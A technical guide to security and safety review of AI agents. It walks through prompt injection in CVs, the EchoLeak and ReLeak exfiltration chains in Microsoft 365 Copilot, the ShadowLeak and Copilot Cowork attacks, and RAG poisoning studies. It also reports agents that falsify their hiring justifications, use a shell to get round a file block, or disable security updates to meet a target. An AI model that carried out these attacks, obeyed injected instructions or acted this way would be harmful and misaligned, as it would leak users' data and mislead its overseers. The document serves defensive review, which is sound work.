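# Security and safety review of AI agents with tools, retrieval and memory before deployment

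## How tools, retrieval and memory change what a review must cover

A large language model is a program that continues text by predicting one small piece (a token) at a time. By itself, it produces only text. An AI agent is a system in which such a model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and uses the results to choose the next ones. Organisations use agents to answer customers, write software, handle purchases and screen job applicants.

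A pre-deployment review is the decision about whether an agent should go live, together with the evidence behind it. Much of the work is ordinary software security, such as checking who can log in, which servers the system can reach and what it records. The unfamiliar part is that the component choosing the agent's next step works from ordinary language, much of which comes from people outside the organisation.

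In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Anyone who wants to use an agent for more than this needs to know where in the system the risk arises, and the simplest way to find out is to follow one request through the system.

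### One request, step by step

Suppose a company gives its recruiters an agent that can search a document store, keep notes between sessions, look up calendars, change an applicant's status and send email. A recruiter asks it to check whether an applicant meets the requirements for a job and, if she does, to arrange an interview.

The model's context is all the text it receives for one response. It begins with the recruiter's request and the developer's standing instructions, which describe the model's role, the hiring rules and the available tools. The software around the model, known as the harness, assembles the context and keeps adding to it.

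Documents come next, through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes the usual mechanism. A retriever turns the query into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), searches an index for the passages with the closest embeddings, and appends those passages to the context. In this example, it retrieves the job description, a page of hiring policy and the applicant's CV. The harness may also add something from persistent memory, which is information the agent stores in one session and reads back in later ones. This might be a note that the hiring manager accepts a professional certificate in place of a degree.

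The model's output has no outside effect by itself. To act, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies the details, such as looking up the hiring manager's calendar for next week. Ordinary software executes the request, using whatever credentials the organisation has given the agent. The result is added to the context as text, and the model chooses its next step, which may be a request to send an invitation. The cycle repeats until the agent reaches its goal, exhausts its budget or refuses.

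| Step | Who could have written the text | What the system can now do |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The developer, or anyone able to edit the configuration | Answer within a role |
| Request | The recruiter, or someone using the recruiter's account | Start work on a task |
| Retrieved documents | Colleagues (job description, policy) and the applicant (CV) | Base its choices on a stranger's text |
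| Recalled memories | The agent, summarising earlier sessions, and so indirectly anyone whose text was in them | Rely on a conclusion without its source |
| Model's choice | The model, under the influence of every row above | Ask for any tool on its list |
| Tool call | The model; ordinary software executes it | Read records, change a status, send email |
| Tool result | Whoever runs the tool, and whoever wrote the data it returns, such as a calendar entry | Feed new text into the next choice |
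| Next choice | The model, with all the earlier text still in its context | Act again, on the strength of the first action |

The model receives all of this as one continuous text. Dehghantanha's survey treats a small set of components as trusted: the model's weights and standing instructions, the software that executes tools, the store of passwords and keys, and the pipeline that indexes the company's own documents. Requests, outside content and tool results are untrusted. The model's output is too, since the survey treats the model as an "untrusted code generator". The step between writing a tool call and executing it is therefore important, because ordinary software can still check the call and reject it.

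### What each part adds

Tools let an agent act on its mistakes. If a chatbot misreads a CV, the recruiter gets a poor paragraph and can ignore it, but an agent with email access may reject the applicant before anyone checks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, bases a tool's risk on three things: the data it can read, the records or settings it can change, and whether it can send anything outside. A recruiting agent's tools can differ widely in these respects. The calendar lookup only reads data, the status tool changes a record, and the email tool sends information outside the company. A review therefore needs to describe what each tool can do, because "connected to the HR system" is too vague to assess the agent's risk.

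Retrieval changes who can be an attacker. Dehghantanha distinguishes an outsider who sends requests to the agent from a malicious content provider, who only has to control something the agent will read and may never use the system. A job applicant is in the second position. Retrieval can also expose restricted documents. If the index ignores the access rules on the original files, the agent can show a recruiter documents that the recruiter has no right to open. A reviewer therefore needs to list who can write to each source and who is entitled to read it.

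Memory carries an error into later sessions, even when no attacker is involved. For example, the agent might wrongly note that applicants from a certain agency have already passed the technical test. Even if the company deletes the CV that led to this note, the note will still affect decisions about other applicants. The Frontier Model Forum also describes agents carrying a flawed premise forward long after the original source is gone.

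How long a compromise lasts depends on where the malicious content is stored. In Dehghantanha's classification, a malicious prompt lasts for one session, a poisoned document until it is removed from the index, and a planted memory until it is deleted. Restarting the agent clears only the session, so reviewers assessing how the organisation would recover need to consider the document store and the memory separately.

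### Hidden text in a CV

Prompt injection means getting a model to follow instructions placed in its input by someone with no authority to give them. It is direct when that person types the instructions into the system, and indirect when the instructions arrive in a document, message or tool result. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, uses the standard example of indirect injection, in which a job applicant adds a line to a CV, in white text on a white page, telling any AI system to approve the application. A recruiter who opens the file won't notice the line, but software will extract it with the rest of the text, and the model may act on it.

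*ResumeShield* (2026) defines the weakness behind hidden instructions in CVs as untrusted candidate text reaching the instruction channel. White text is one way to deliver such instructions, so removing hidden text would still let through instructions written in plain black type.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested both kinds of injection on four models with synthetic CVs. In the direct tests, a user without the necessary permission asked the screening system to drop a mandatory qualification and shortlist the candidate. When the model had only the hiring rule to go on, it complied 65% of the time. The same request from an authorised administrator would have been a legitimate exception, so you cannot tell from a request's wording whether it is an attack. In the indirect tests, the researchers placed instructions at the top, middle or end of the CV. Without protection,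 three of the four models frequently followed them. The researchers did not adapt their attacks to the defences, so a determined applicant might do better.

Some real job applicants hide text in their CVs. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, ran a detector over 196,682 CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ and flagged 2,030, about 1%. The true rate could be lower or higher. From hand checks, the team estimated that 86% of the flags were correct; the rest were things like decorative lettering and debris from file conversion. The team also found no hidden text in 100 CVs that the detector had passed, but with a sample that small, the detector could still have missed hidden text in up to about 3% of the CVs it passed, which is more than the share it flagged.

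The content of the hidden text matters more for a review. In over 90% of the flagged CVs, it was keywords or invented experience, with no instructions. Applicants were already hiding such text in 2019, before screening by language model was common. Zhang and colleagues count it as prompt injection, but under the narrower definition above it is false evidence, and even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop it. Their percentages imply that roughly 140 CVs, or one in 1,400, contained actual instructions. A large employer could still expect to receive several of these a year.

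### Why SQL injection has a cure and prompt injection may not

In an article published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C, a technical director there, disputes a comparison that security engineers find natural, between prompt injection and SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a fragment of SQL into a field meant for other data, such as a surname. If the program inserts that text into its query without safeguards, the database executes the fragment. Attackers have copied and altered whole databases this way.

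Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection without anyone having to recognise the attack. The program sends the database a fixed query with a placeholder and supplies the surname separately. The database determines what the query does before it fills in the placeholder, so it treats whatever the attacker typed as a surname.

A parameterised query works because the database handles the query and the values inserted into it by different mechanisms. A language model processes the developer's rule and the applicant's sentence in the same way, as text from which it predicts the next token, and has no equivalent of the query's placeholder. Developers can train a model to prioritise certain instructions, mark off outside text, or scan for suspicious phrases. David C argues that all of these measures overlay a distinction on a technology that does not have one. They are probabilistic controls, which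 means they work only some of the time.

The argument is strongest as a description of current models. David C goes further and judges that there is "a good chance" the problem will never go away. Better training could conceivably make failures very rare, but a low failure rate is less reassuring against attackers than against accidents, because an attacker chooses the input and can keep rewording it. A review does not depend on David C's prediction, because reviewers only need to know whether they can rely on the model to keep instructions and data apart at deployment, and at present they cannot.

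David C prefers another comparison, with the confused deputy, a program that can be induced to use its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an update agent with write access across a company's machines. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it. In another of their examples, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and inherits the agent's power to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks normal because every action comes from a trusted identity.

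Programmers can fix a conventional confused deputy by making it check whose authority is behind each request. In an agent, the model that interprets the request is itself the component that can be confused, which is why David C calls models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises assuming that an attacker who can reach the model has direct access to its tools, and asking how bad that would be. Protection should then rest mainly on deterministic controls, which are limits that ordinary software enforces and the model's text cannot change.

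He also passes on a rule of thumb from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes someone's text drops to that person's privileges. This severely limits the hiring agent, because an applicant cannot shortlist herself and so a model reading her CV should not be able to shortlist her either. The model can still return an assessment, and a recruiter or separate software can decide what to do with it. Roy and colleagues describe the same division as an option for employers, in which the model judges qualifications and other parts of the workflow handle selection rules and exceptions.

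### The decision a review has to reach

If no product removes prompt injection, some risk will remain at launch. A named person must accept or refuse this residual risk, meaning the risk left after controls are in place. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC wants organisations to decide before deployment who owns the system, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. Without those names, nobody has accepted the risk, and reviewers have nobody to report to.

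A review ends in one of four decisions: approve, approve with limits, redesign or refuse. Approval without limits suits an agent whose worst behaviour the organisation could tolerate, even if an attacker controlled it. An agent that can only draft interview questions from the company's own job descriptions might qualify.

Most useful agents will need limits. The six agencies recommend deploying in phases, expanding access and autonomy as evaluation supports it and reducing them after failures. The hiring agent might start by summarising CVs for one department, without the email tool and with a recruiter making every status change. The software has to enforce these limits, because a standing instruction telling the model not to send email is just more text in the context, with the same weakness as the other text there.

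Redesign is appropriate when the system's structure is at fault, for example when the same model reads the CV and has the power to shortlist. Tightening the wording or adding a filter would not change that. Refusal is appropriate when the remaining risk is more than the organisation can bear, and David C says such systems may not be a good use for a language model. The NCSC's test, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, is whether the organisation can "understand, monitor or contain" what the agent does. The six agencies ask organisations to consider other solutions first, including dropping a low-value process.

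The NCSC returned to the subject in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models had taken unauthorised actions. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that its interim advice is to work out how much autonomy the task needs, identify what could go wrong before deployment, and avoid relying solely on a model's built-in safeguards. The outcome of a review applies only to the configuration reviewed. Roy and colleagues point out that changing the model, prompts, screening rules or permissions can alter the behaviour on which the earlier decision rested. Adding an email tool to an approved agent therefore calls for a new decision.

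### Safety assessment and security test

A safety assessment covers any harm the system could do, whether or not it is attacked, while a security test checks only whether an attacker can make it do something it should not. In an example from the six agencies, an agent told to maximise a server's uptime disables security updates because they require reboots. Only a safety assessment would catch this, because nobody has tampered with the agent and it has met its target in a way its owners did not want.

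Roy and colleagues make a similar distinction in hiring between operational readiness, which means judging qualifications properly, and compliance readiness, which means respecting permissions and reporting assessments faithfully. They stress that evidence for one does not establish the other. For example, they found that when models compared two CVs, the order of presentation significantly changed which one they selected. A qualified applicant could therefore lose an interview without any injected text, and an injection test would not detect the problem. A system can also do well on a crude security test by refusing every request for an exception, including those from an administrator entitled to make them.

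Security and safety reviews can both start from System Theoretic Process Analysis, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend for addressing the two together. The method starts with the losses an organisation wants to prevent and works back through the interactions that could produce them. One such loss is the rejection of a qualified applicant, which could result from hidden text in a rival's CV, a stale memory or the order of two files. Requiring a recruiter to confirm each rejection addresses all three causes, provided the recruiter checks the CV itself and doesn't rely on the model's explanation. In the tests by Roy and colleagues, attempts at manipulation reversed 93 decisions, and a new problem appeared in the stated justification in all 93. In one of them, the record of an unmet requirement had changed to "met", with reasons to support the change.

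## The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot and output validation

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that answers employees' questions using their email, files, internal sites and chat history. Like the hiring agent, it reads strangers' text alongside private records, because anyone can send an employee an email. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, showed that a single email could make Copilot send private data to an outsider, even if the employee never opened the email or clicked on anything. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and its number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft had defences at several points, and the attack got past all of them.

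### From an email to a web request

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' report on the flaw. The attacker needed no account with the company and could write from any address. Microsoft used a classifier to keep prompt injections from reaching the model. The discoverers got their email past it by wording the instructions as a request to the employee and never mentioning an AI. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic training examples, but an attack that reads like ordinary office correspondence is also hard to detect.

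Copilot then had to retrieve the email. An email about one subject would come up only when an employee asked about something similar, so the researchers wrote a long email made up of guides to different staff matters, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in each guide. If the retriever splits long messages into passages, each passage has its own embedding and matches different questions. Microsoft has not published how its retriever works and Ravia gives no success rate, but the email did come up for questions on various topics. At this stage, Copilot did not keep emails from strangers separate from internal files. In *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public material, Reddy and Gujral (2025) treat this as a failure of least privilege.

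With both in its context, the model followed the instructions to find the most sensitive information there and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. A server can log the full address of every request, so opening the link would send the data to the attacker.

Copilot's software removed outside links from answers before employees saw them, but it missed some of the ways to write a link in Markdown, the notation Copilot uses to format text. The team then replaced the link with an image, because a browser fetches images when it displays an answer, without the employee clicking anything.

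The browser still enforced a content security policy, a list of the addresses a page may load content from. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but Microsoft Teams was, and one Teams service would fetch any outside page on request. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams then contacted the attacker's server. The team had also found a route through SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal sites, but it worked only if the employee first accepted an invitation from the attacker.

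Copilot normally names the sources of its answers, which might have alerted the employee. But the email contained an instruction not to mention the email, and Copilot followed that instruction.

### What Microsoft fixed and what came back

Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. In the advisory, as reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft describes the flaw as fully mitigated, says customers do not need to do anything, and answers "No" to whether anyone had exploited it. Ravia also reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Most organisations using Copilot were probably still exposed until the fix, since the team knew of no setting that would have stopped the attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out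 of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5.

Microsoft's changes are less clear. Reddy and Gujral, relying on reports, mention an option to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts, and the removal of images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming content. They tested no defences, but they expect that restricting where requests can go would stop the automatic leak, and that separating trusted from untrusted text or checking the format of answers would not. They seem too pessimistic about format checks, because a check that permits no images leaves the browser with nothing to fetch.

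Ravia calls EchoLeak the first attack of its kind on a major AI application, arguing that earlier ones needed the user to direct the assistant to a malicious page or could extract only limited data. But Simon Willison, in a post on *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, describes the underlying method as an extension of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

It also persisted after the fix. In *ReLeak*, Simonovich (2026), of the same research group, now part of Cato Networks, describes three more ways for an email to extract data from Copilot without a click. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data left through an image address, a saved file link or code. Microsoft closed the three routes between 17 September and 15 November 2026, and the researchers knew of no real attacks. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports that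 the image request went through Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which was already on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia published in 2025. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made".

Organisations that buy an assistant like this can't inspect or repair its filters. They can ask the vendor which addresses its interface is allowed to contact, and restrict what the assistant can read, which limits how much data can leak when a filter fails.

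In EchoLeak's record in the GCVE vulnerability database, Microsoft classified the flaw under CWE-74, the category for programs that pass on output without neutralising the parts another component will act on. Such output is easier to check than an incoming email. The classifier had to detect the intent of a stranger's message, whereas ordinary code can determine whether an answer contains an image from an outside server.

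Output validation means using ordinary code to check that what a model or tool returns is safe and well formed for the place it goes next. Text that is harmless in one place can be dangerous in another, so each destination needs its own requirements.

### Web pages and chat windows

A browser doesn't distinguish between a developer's script and one generated by a model. If the model's answer contains a script and the page inserts it unchanged, the script may run with the logged-in user's access. This is a standard example in *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, an entry in a list of risks from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). The remedy is escaping, which converts characters with a special meaning into a form the browser only displays. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence insecure output handling* advises choosing the escaping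 to suit the exact place where the text is inserted, since text that is safe in the body of a page may not be safe inside a script.

An interface that displays headings and links can't escape all markup. It should convert the answer into page elements and discard any that aren't on a short list of permitted ones. Copilot's filter instead looked for a forbidden notation and let everything else through. After conversion, all the ways of writing a link produce the same element, so developers don't have to anticipate each one.

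The safest rule for images is to display only those the application stores itself. A content security policy can help enforce this, but several products have leaked data through addresses on their own allowlists. Willison collects many such cases in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*.

| Product | What the list allowed | How data could reach an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | Microsoft Teams | A Teams service fetched outside pages on request |
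| Salesforce Agentforce, 2025 | A content domain whose registration had expired | Researchers registered the domain themselves |
| Google Antigravity, 2025 | A site for logging web requests | Anyone could create a log there and read it |
| Superhuman, 2026 | Google Docs | Google Forms, on the same domain, saved data sent in an image request |
| Claude Cowork, 2026 | Anthropic's own programming interface | The agent uploaded files with an attacker's account key |

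Most of these addresses belonged to reputable companies. A reviewer therefore needs to check what an outsider could do with each permitted address, including whether it forwards requests or stores what strangers send. Someone also has to recheck the list, because domains expire and services gain features.

Even ordinary links can leak data without a click. The security company PromptArmor notes that messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch a preview of any link in a message, which sends the same kind of request as clicking it. If an agent replies through such an app, either previews should be turned off or the agent's software should block any link it hasn't checked.

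### Links the agent opens itself

None of this helps if the agent has a tool for opening web pages. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to a user's Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing what it found. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time they tested it. The request left from OpenAI's servers, so it might not appear in the user's browser or in their company's monitoring of its own machines. For a hosted agent, the vendor has to check outgoing requests.

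OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a system that checks a link's exact address against an index of public pages, compiled by a crawler with no access to users' conversations. If the address was already public, it probably doesn't contain this user's secrets, and the agent may open it. Otherwise the agent looks for another source or the user sees a warning. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* adds that the warning can show the information the agent would send. OpenAI rejected a simple list of trusted sites, partly because many reputable sites can redirect a visitor elsewhere, and partly because frequent warnings teach people to click through them.

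Anthropic took a similar approach with a page-fetching tool for its model Claude. The tool could open addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, but not ones the model had composed. It could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Willison describes how Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and persuaded the model to spell out what it knew about the user by following one link per letter. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages.

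In Paul's attack, the choice of links encoded the secret. Choosing one of 26 links conveys about 4.7 bits of information (log₂ 26), and choosing one of a thousand conveys about 10, so a few dozen requests can carry a password. An index of public pages would not prevent this by itself, since an attacker could publish the pages and wait for the crawler to find them. Limiting the number of requests per task would reduce what can leak. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, by an outside researcher, concludes that OpenAI's system makes attacks more complex without solving the problem. OpenAI promises only to prevent quiet leaks through the URL and makes no claim about whether the page is trustworthy.

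### Databases and command lines

Parameterised queries work well for a model's output, because the database receiving it is conventional software, but they don't help with text going into the model. Instead of writing SQL, the hiring agent can choose from a few lookups that the developer has written, such as "applicants for a job", and supply a job number. Ordinary code checks that the value is a whole number and passes it to the database as a parameter. OWASP's 2025 entry warns against running SQL from a model without parameterised queries, and against building file paths from its output, which can lead to files outside the intended folder. If the model supplies a document number instead of a path, the software can look up the path itself.

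A shell, the program that executes typed commands, is more dangerous because one line can read a file, change it and send it elsewhere. The Isle of Man centre advises against ever executing a model's output automatically. If an agent needs a particular program, the developer can set in advance which program runs and pass each value to it separately, so that punctuation in a value can't start a second command.

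Agents that write software often need a general shell, and checks on their other tools then provide much less protection. In the Antigravity case, the file-reading tool blocked access to a file that held passwords, so the model used a shell command to display it. Restrictions have to apply to the whole environment where commands run, for example by keeping passwords out of it and blocking its network access. Reviewers should test these restrictions, since one of the ReLeak routes got past a documented block on outgoing traffic.

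Typed parameters don't check permissions, so the database or the service in front of it has to check separately whether this recruiter may see applicant 4127.

### Other software, and an output that passes its schema

Programs usually exchange data in a fixed format such as JSON, which pairs field names with values. A schema lists the permitted fields and the type of each. Checking output against the schema catches missing fields, text where a number belongs, and extra fields that another program might act on. Range checks then reject values outside set limits, such as an interview at three in the morning or a score of 140 out of 100.

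Suppose the hiring agent invites applicants to interviews through a tool whose schema requires an applicant number, one of three message templates, a date and time, and a note of up to 500 characters. The model returns this:

```json
{
  "applicant_id": 4127,
  "template": "interview_invitation",
  "interview_time": "2027-01-14T10:00:00Z",
  "note": "The other finalist has asked for a salary of 52,000."
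}
```

The output passes validation because every field is present, the types are right, the template is on the list, the time is on a working day and the note is short. But it would also disclose a rival's salary expectations to an applicant, perhaps because her CV contained an instruction to find them out.

The software can also check the output against facts the model did not supply. For example, it can confirm that 4127 is the applicant whose file the recruiter opened and that the manager is free at ten. The note is harder to check, because a scan for salary figures would catch this wording but miss "the other finalist wants about what you earn now". The surest solution is to delete the note field and let the template supply the words. Otherwise, a recruiter has to read each note before it goes out.

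Output without free text can still contain false answers. In the tests by Roy and colleagues, manipulation changed an unmet requirement to "met", and checking the output against a schema that accepts both values wouldn't catch the error. The correct answer has to come from outside the model, such as from a register of professional certificates or a recruiter looking at the CV.

A real product had the same gap between form and meaning. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* documents an attack on a Microsoft agent in Microsoft 365. The user adds a skill (a file of instructions for a certain kind of task) that someone else has shared online and that contains hidden instructions. When the user asks for a summary of the week, the agent gets download links for recent files, and these links work for anyone who has them. It puts the links into the addresses of images in a Teams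 message, which it sends to the user. When the user opens the message, the app requests the images, and the requests send the links to the attacker.

Each step looked legitimate. The agent was allowed to create download links, the message was well formed, and the recipient was the agent's own user. Microsoft normally required approval for sending messages but made an exception for messages to oneself. That exception would be reasonable if the message stayed in the inbox, but displaying the message caused requests to be sent outside the company. The software could have prevented this by removing remote images from the agent's messages and protecting the download links like passwords.

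The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could be as low as about 55% (at 95% confidence), which would still be useful to an attacker. The attack also worked on the more capable of the two models the product was using, Claude Opus 4.7, which searched more thoroughly and leaked more files. PromptArmor suggests that administrators restrict access and block downloads of sensitive files, although users then can't print or sync those files or open them in Word or Excel.

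### People who read the output

Before showing an answer to a person, the software should check where the answer came from and whether it contains private data. EchoLeak's instruction not to mention the email worked because the model could influence which sources were shown. The retrieval software can list the documents that entered the context without relying on the model, and mark any that came from outside the organisation. If the model quotes a document, code can confirm that the quoted words appear there but not that they support the conclusion, so the reader needs a link to the passage.

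Scanners can find private data with a recognisable form, such as card numbers, passwords and access keys. They do less well with descriptions of someone's illness or data the model has encoded. Reddy and Gujral expect scanning alone to fail against a leak like EchoLeak. Whether data is private also depends on who receives it. The recruiter needs an applicant's telephone number but other applicants have no right to it, so the scanner has to take the recipient into account.

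People who approve an agent's actions need to see exactly what it will send. In Copilot Cowork, users could expand a panel showing the agent's completed steps, but it didn't show the content of the malicious message. Even if the panel had included an approval button, users would have been approving content they couldn't see. For an email, the reviewer should see the final recipients, the text and the full address behind each link.

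### Tool results on their way into the context

Tool results need checking too, because the model will base its next step on them. The hiring agent's calendar lookup might return the title and description of every meeting, and an outsider can write both by sending an invitation. The agent only needs to know when the manager is free, so the software should pass on only the times. It should also check that the result is of a plausible size and concerns the right person, since the wrong applicant's record can do harm even without an attacker.

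Software can remove hidden text, remote images and unneeded links from web pages and emails, even though it can't reduce them to a few numbers. Microsoft reportedly did this with images and some links after EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral also suggest marking outside text so that the model treats it as having no authority, but the marking helps only when the model follows it. If the software keeps its own record of which text came from outside, it can enforce rules such as allowing no links in an answer based on a stranger's email.

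A further proposal is to have the assistant answer from internal sources unless the user asks for outside ones. This would have blocked EchoLeak for most questions, but it would also have made the assistant less useful, since an employee asking about a project may well need the supplier's latest email. The hiring agent can't exclude outside text in this way, because it has to read an applicant's CV to assess her. No check on incoming text can guarantee that a CV is free of instructions, so the checks on what the agent does afterwards have to allow for some getting through.

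### OWASP's lower ranking

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of risks for language model applications on 3 August 2026. Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth, further than any other entry. An organisation short of time might take this as a reason to do less about it.

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, attributes output handling's fall in the ranking to the other risks having become more urgent. This is plausible for excessive agency, meaning agents with more power than they need, which rose from sixth to third as agents spread. It doesn't fully explain the fall, because all five entries that ranked below output handling in 2025 now rank above it, including the one for weaknesses in retrieval indexes, which fell a place and whose scope did not change. Output handling must also have scored lower relative to that entry in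 the combined votes and incident data that OWASP uses to produce the ranking.

A rank compares risks across the whole industry and doesn't measure how much a given control would help a given system. It also depends on how people classify attacks that involve several failures. Ravia matched EchoLeak to three OWASP categories and considered prompt injection the best fit, while Microsoft recorded it as a fault in output handling. Both classifications are defensible, but if a tally allows only one category per incident, the choice between them determines whether output checks appear to matter.

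OWASP widened the entry but ranked it lower. According to Invicti, it now covers text that can control a programmer's terminal, as well as interfaces that automatically fetch outside resources named in a model's output, which is how EchoLeak worked. An agent that displays answers in a browser, sends messages or runs commands still needs at least the checks it needed before August, and one that displays remote images probably needs more.

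## Planted documents in retrieval systems

If the hiring agent keeps CVs in the same document store as company policy, an applicant's CV can affect more than her own application. Depending on how the retriever chooses passages, a recruiter who asks whether a professional certificate can replace a degree might get an answer that came from a CV.

### How a passage gets into the context

Before anyone asks a question, indexing software splits each document into passages, often of about 100 words, and stores each with its embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The retriever scores the passages by how similar their vectors are to the question's and adds the top k to the model's context. In most of the experiments below, k is five.

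A common score is cosine similarity. To calculate it, you multiply the two vectors number by number, add up the results and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

Suppose a toy embedding model gives each text three numbers, for how much it concerns certificates, degrees and anything else. The numbers in a real embedding have no such simple meaning. The recruiter's question is (1, 1, 0). The policy page that answers it also covers other rules, so its vector is (2, 1, 2), and its similarity to the question is (1×2 + 1×1 + 0×2) / (√2 × √9) = 3 / 4.24, or about 0.71.

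| Text | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Policy page | (2, 1, 2) | 0.71 |
| Job description | (0, 2, 1) | 0.63 |
| False claim in a CV | (1, 0, 1) | 0.50 |
| The same claim with the question in front of it | (2, 1, 1) | 0.87 |

If k is two, the model receives the policy page and the job description, and not the false claim. But if the applicant puts the likely question in front of the claim, the vectors of the question and the claim add up to (2, 1, 1) in this toy model. The planted passage then ranks first, and the job description is no longer retrieved. The ranking does not depend on who wrote a passage or whether it is true.

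*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) counts the loss of legitimate evidence as a failure in itself, because it happens before the model has followed any instruction.

### Five planted texts among millions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker needs little access. The attacker could add texts to the document store but could not read it or query the model, and in the harder of two settings knew nothing about the retriever. However, the attacker had to know the question in advance. For each of 100 questions per collection, the team planted five short texts supporting a false answer.

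In the harder setting, a system using Google's PaLM 2 gave the false answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions on the three collections, which held between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts. The attack worked equally well on a Wikipedia chatbot with 21 million texts. A large collection offers little protection, because a planted text competes only with the passages closest to the question.

These rates partly reflect the set-up. The retriever returned five texts, so five planted ones could fill the context. On the first collection, 96% of the retrieved texts were planted, so the model usually had no genuine evidence to compare them with. When the team retrieved 50 texts, about a tenth of them planted, the attack still succeeded 41% of the time on one collection. Against an agent that ran its own searches, it succeeded 52% to 72% of the time.

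Simple defences did little to stop the attack. Rewording the question before the search lowered the attack's success rate from 97% to 87% on the first collection. Removing duplicates had no effect because every planted text was different, and a test for unnatural language failed because a language model had written the texts fluently.

The team also asked 1,000 other questions, and in the harder setting the planted texts changed none of the answers. An organisation's ordinary quality tests would therefore probably miss the attack unless they included the targeted question.

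### One document and newer models

Planting five texts per question is conspicuous, so later researchers tried planting only one, as in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared five single-document attacks on eight models, using only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack. The planted text now had to compete with other passages in the context. The table gives the range of success rates across three collections for three of the attacks.

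| Model | Plain false claim | False claim presented as an update | Instruction to give the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25–44% | 36–57% | 36–59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40–66% | 80–91% | 91–99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30–46% | 69–91% | 53–57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 35–49% | 46–60% | 34–43% |

Newer models were not reliably safer. GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-4o against all three attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted instructions better than GPT-5.2 but still accepted most false updates. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) likewise reports that models resist open contradiction but accept text presented as superseding earlier information. The attack in *ToxicRAG* (2026) is also presented as an update. This weakness will be hard to train away, because organisations use retrieval so that new documents can override what a model learned in training, and a genuine change of policy looks much like a false one.

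*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports success rates of 46.7% against GPT-5.3, 60% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.3% against Llama 4. All three figures are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests very few trials, so the difference between GPT-5.3 and Claude could easily be chance. All three models now have successors, so a reviewer should repeat such tests on the model that will go live.

### Reranking and filters

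Many real systems have a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the candidates. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that splitting documents and reranking the passages cut the success of the PoisonedRAG attack from 84–93% to 12–17%. Splitting had broken up the planted texts, and rerankers favour passages that answer the question on their own.

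The team then adapted the attack so that each fragment made sense by itself and scored well with a similar reranker. The success rate returned to 89–96%, and four published defences reduced it only to 65–86%. A company that had tested its system only with the 2024 attack would have thought the system was fairly safe.

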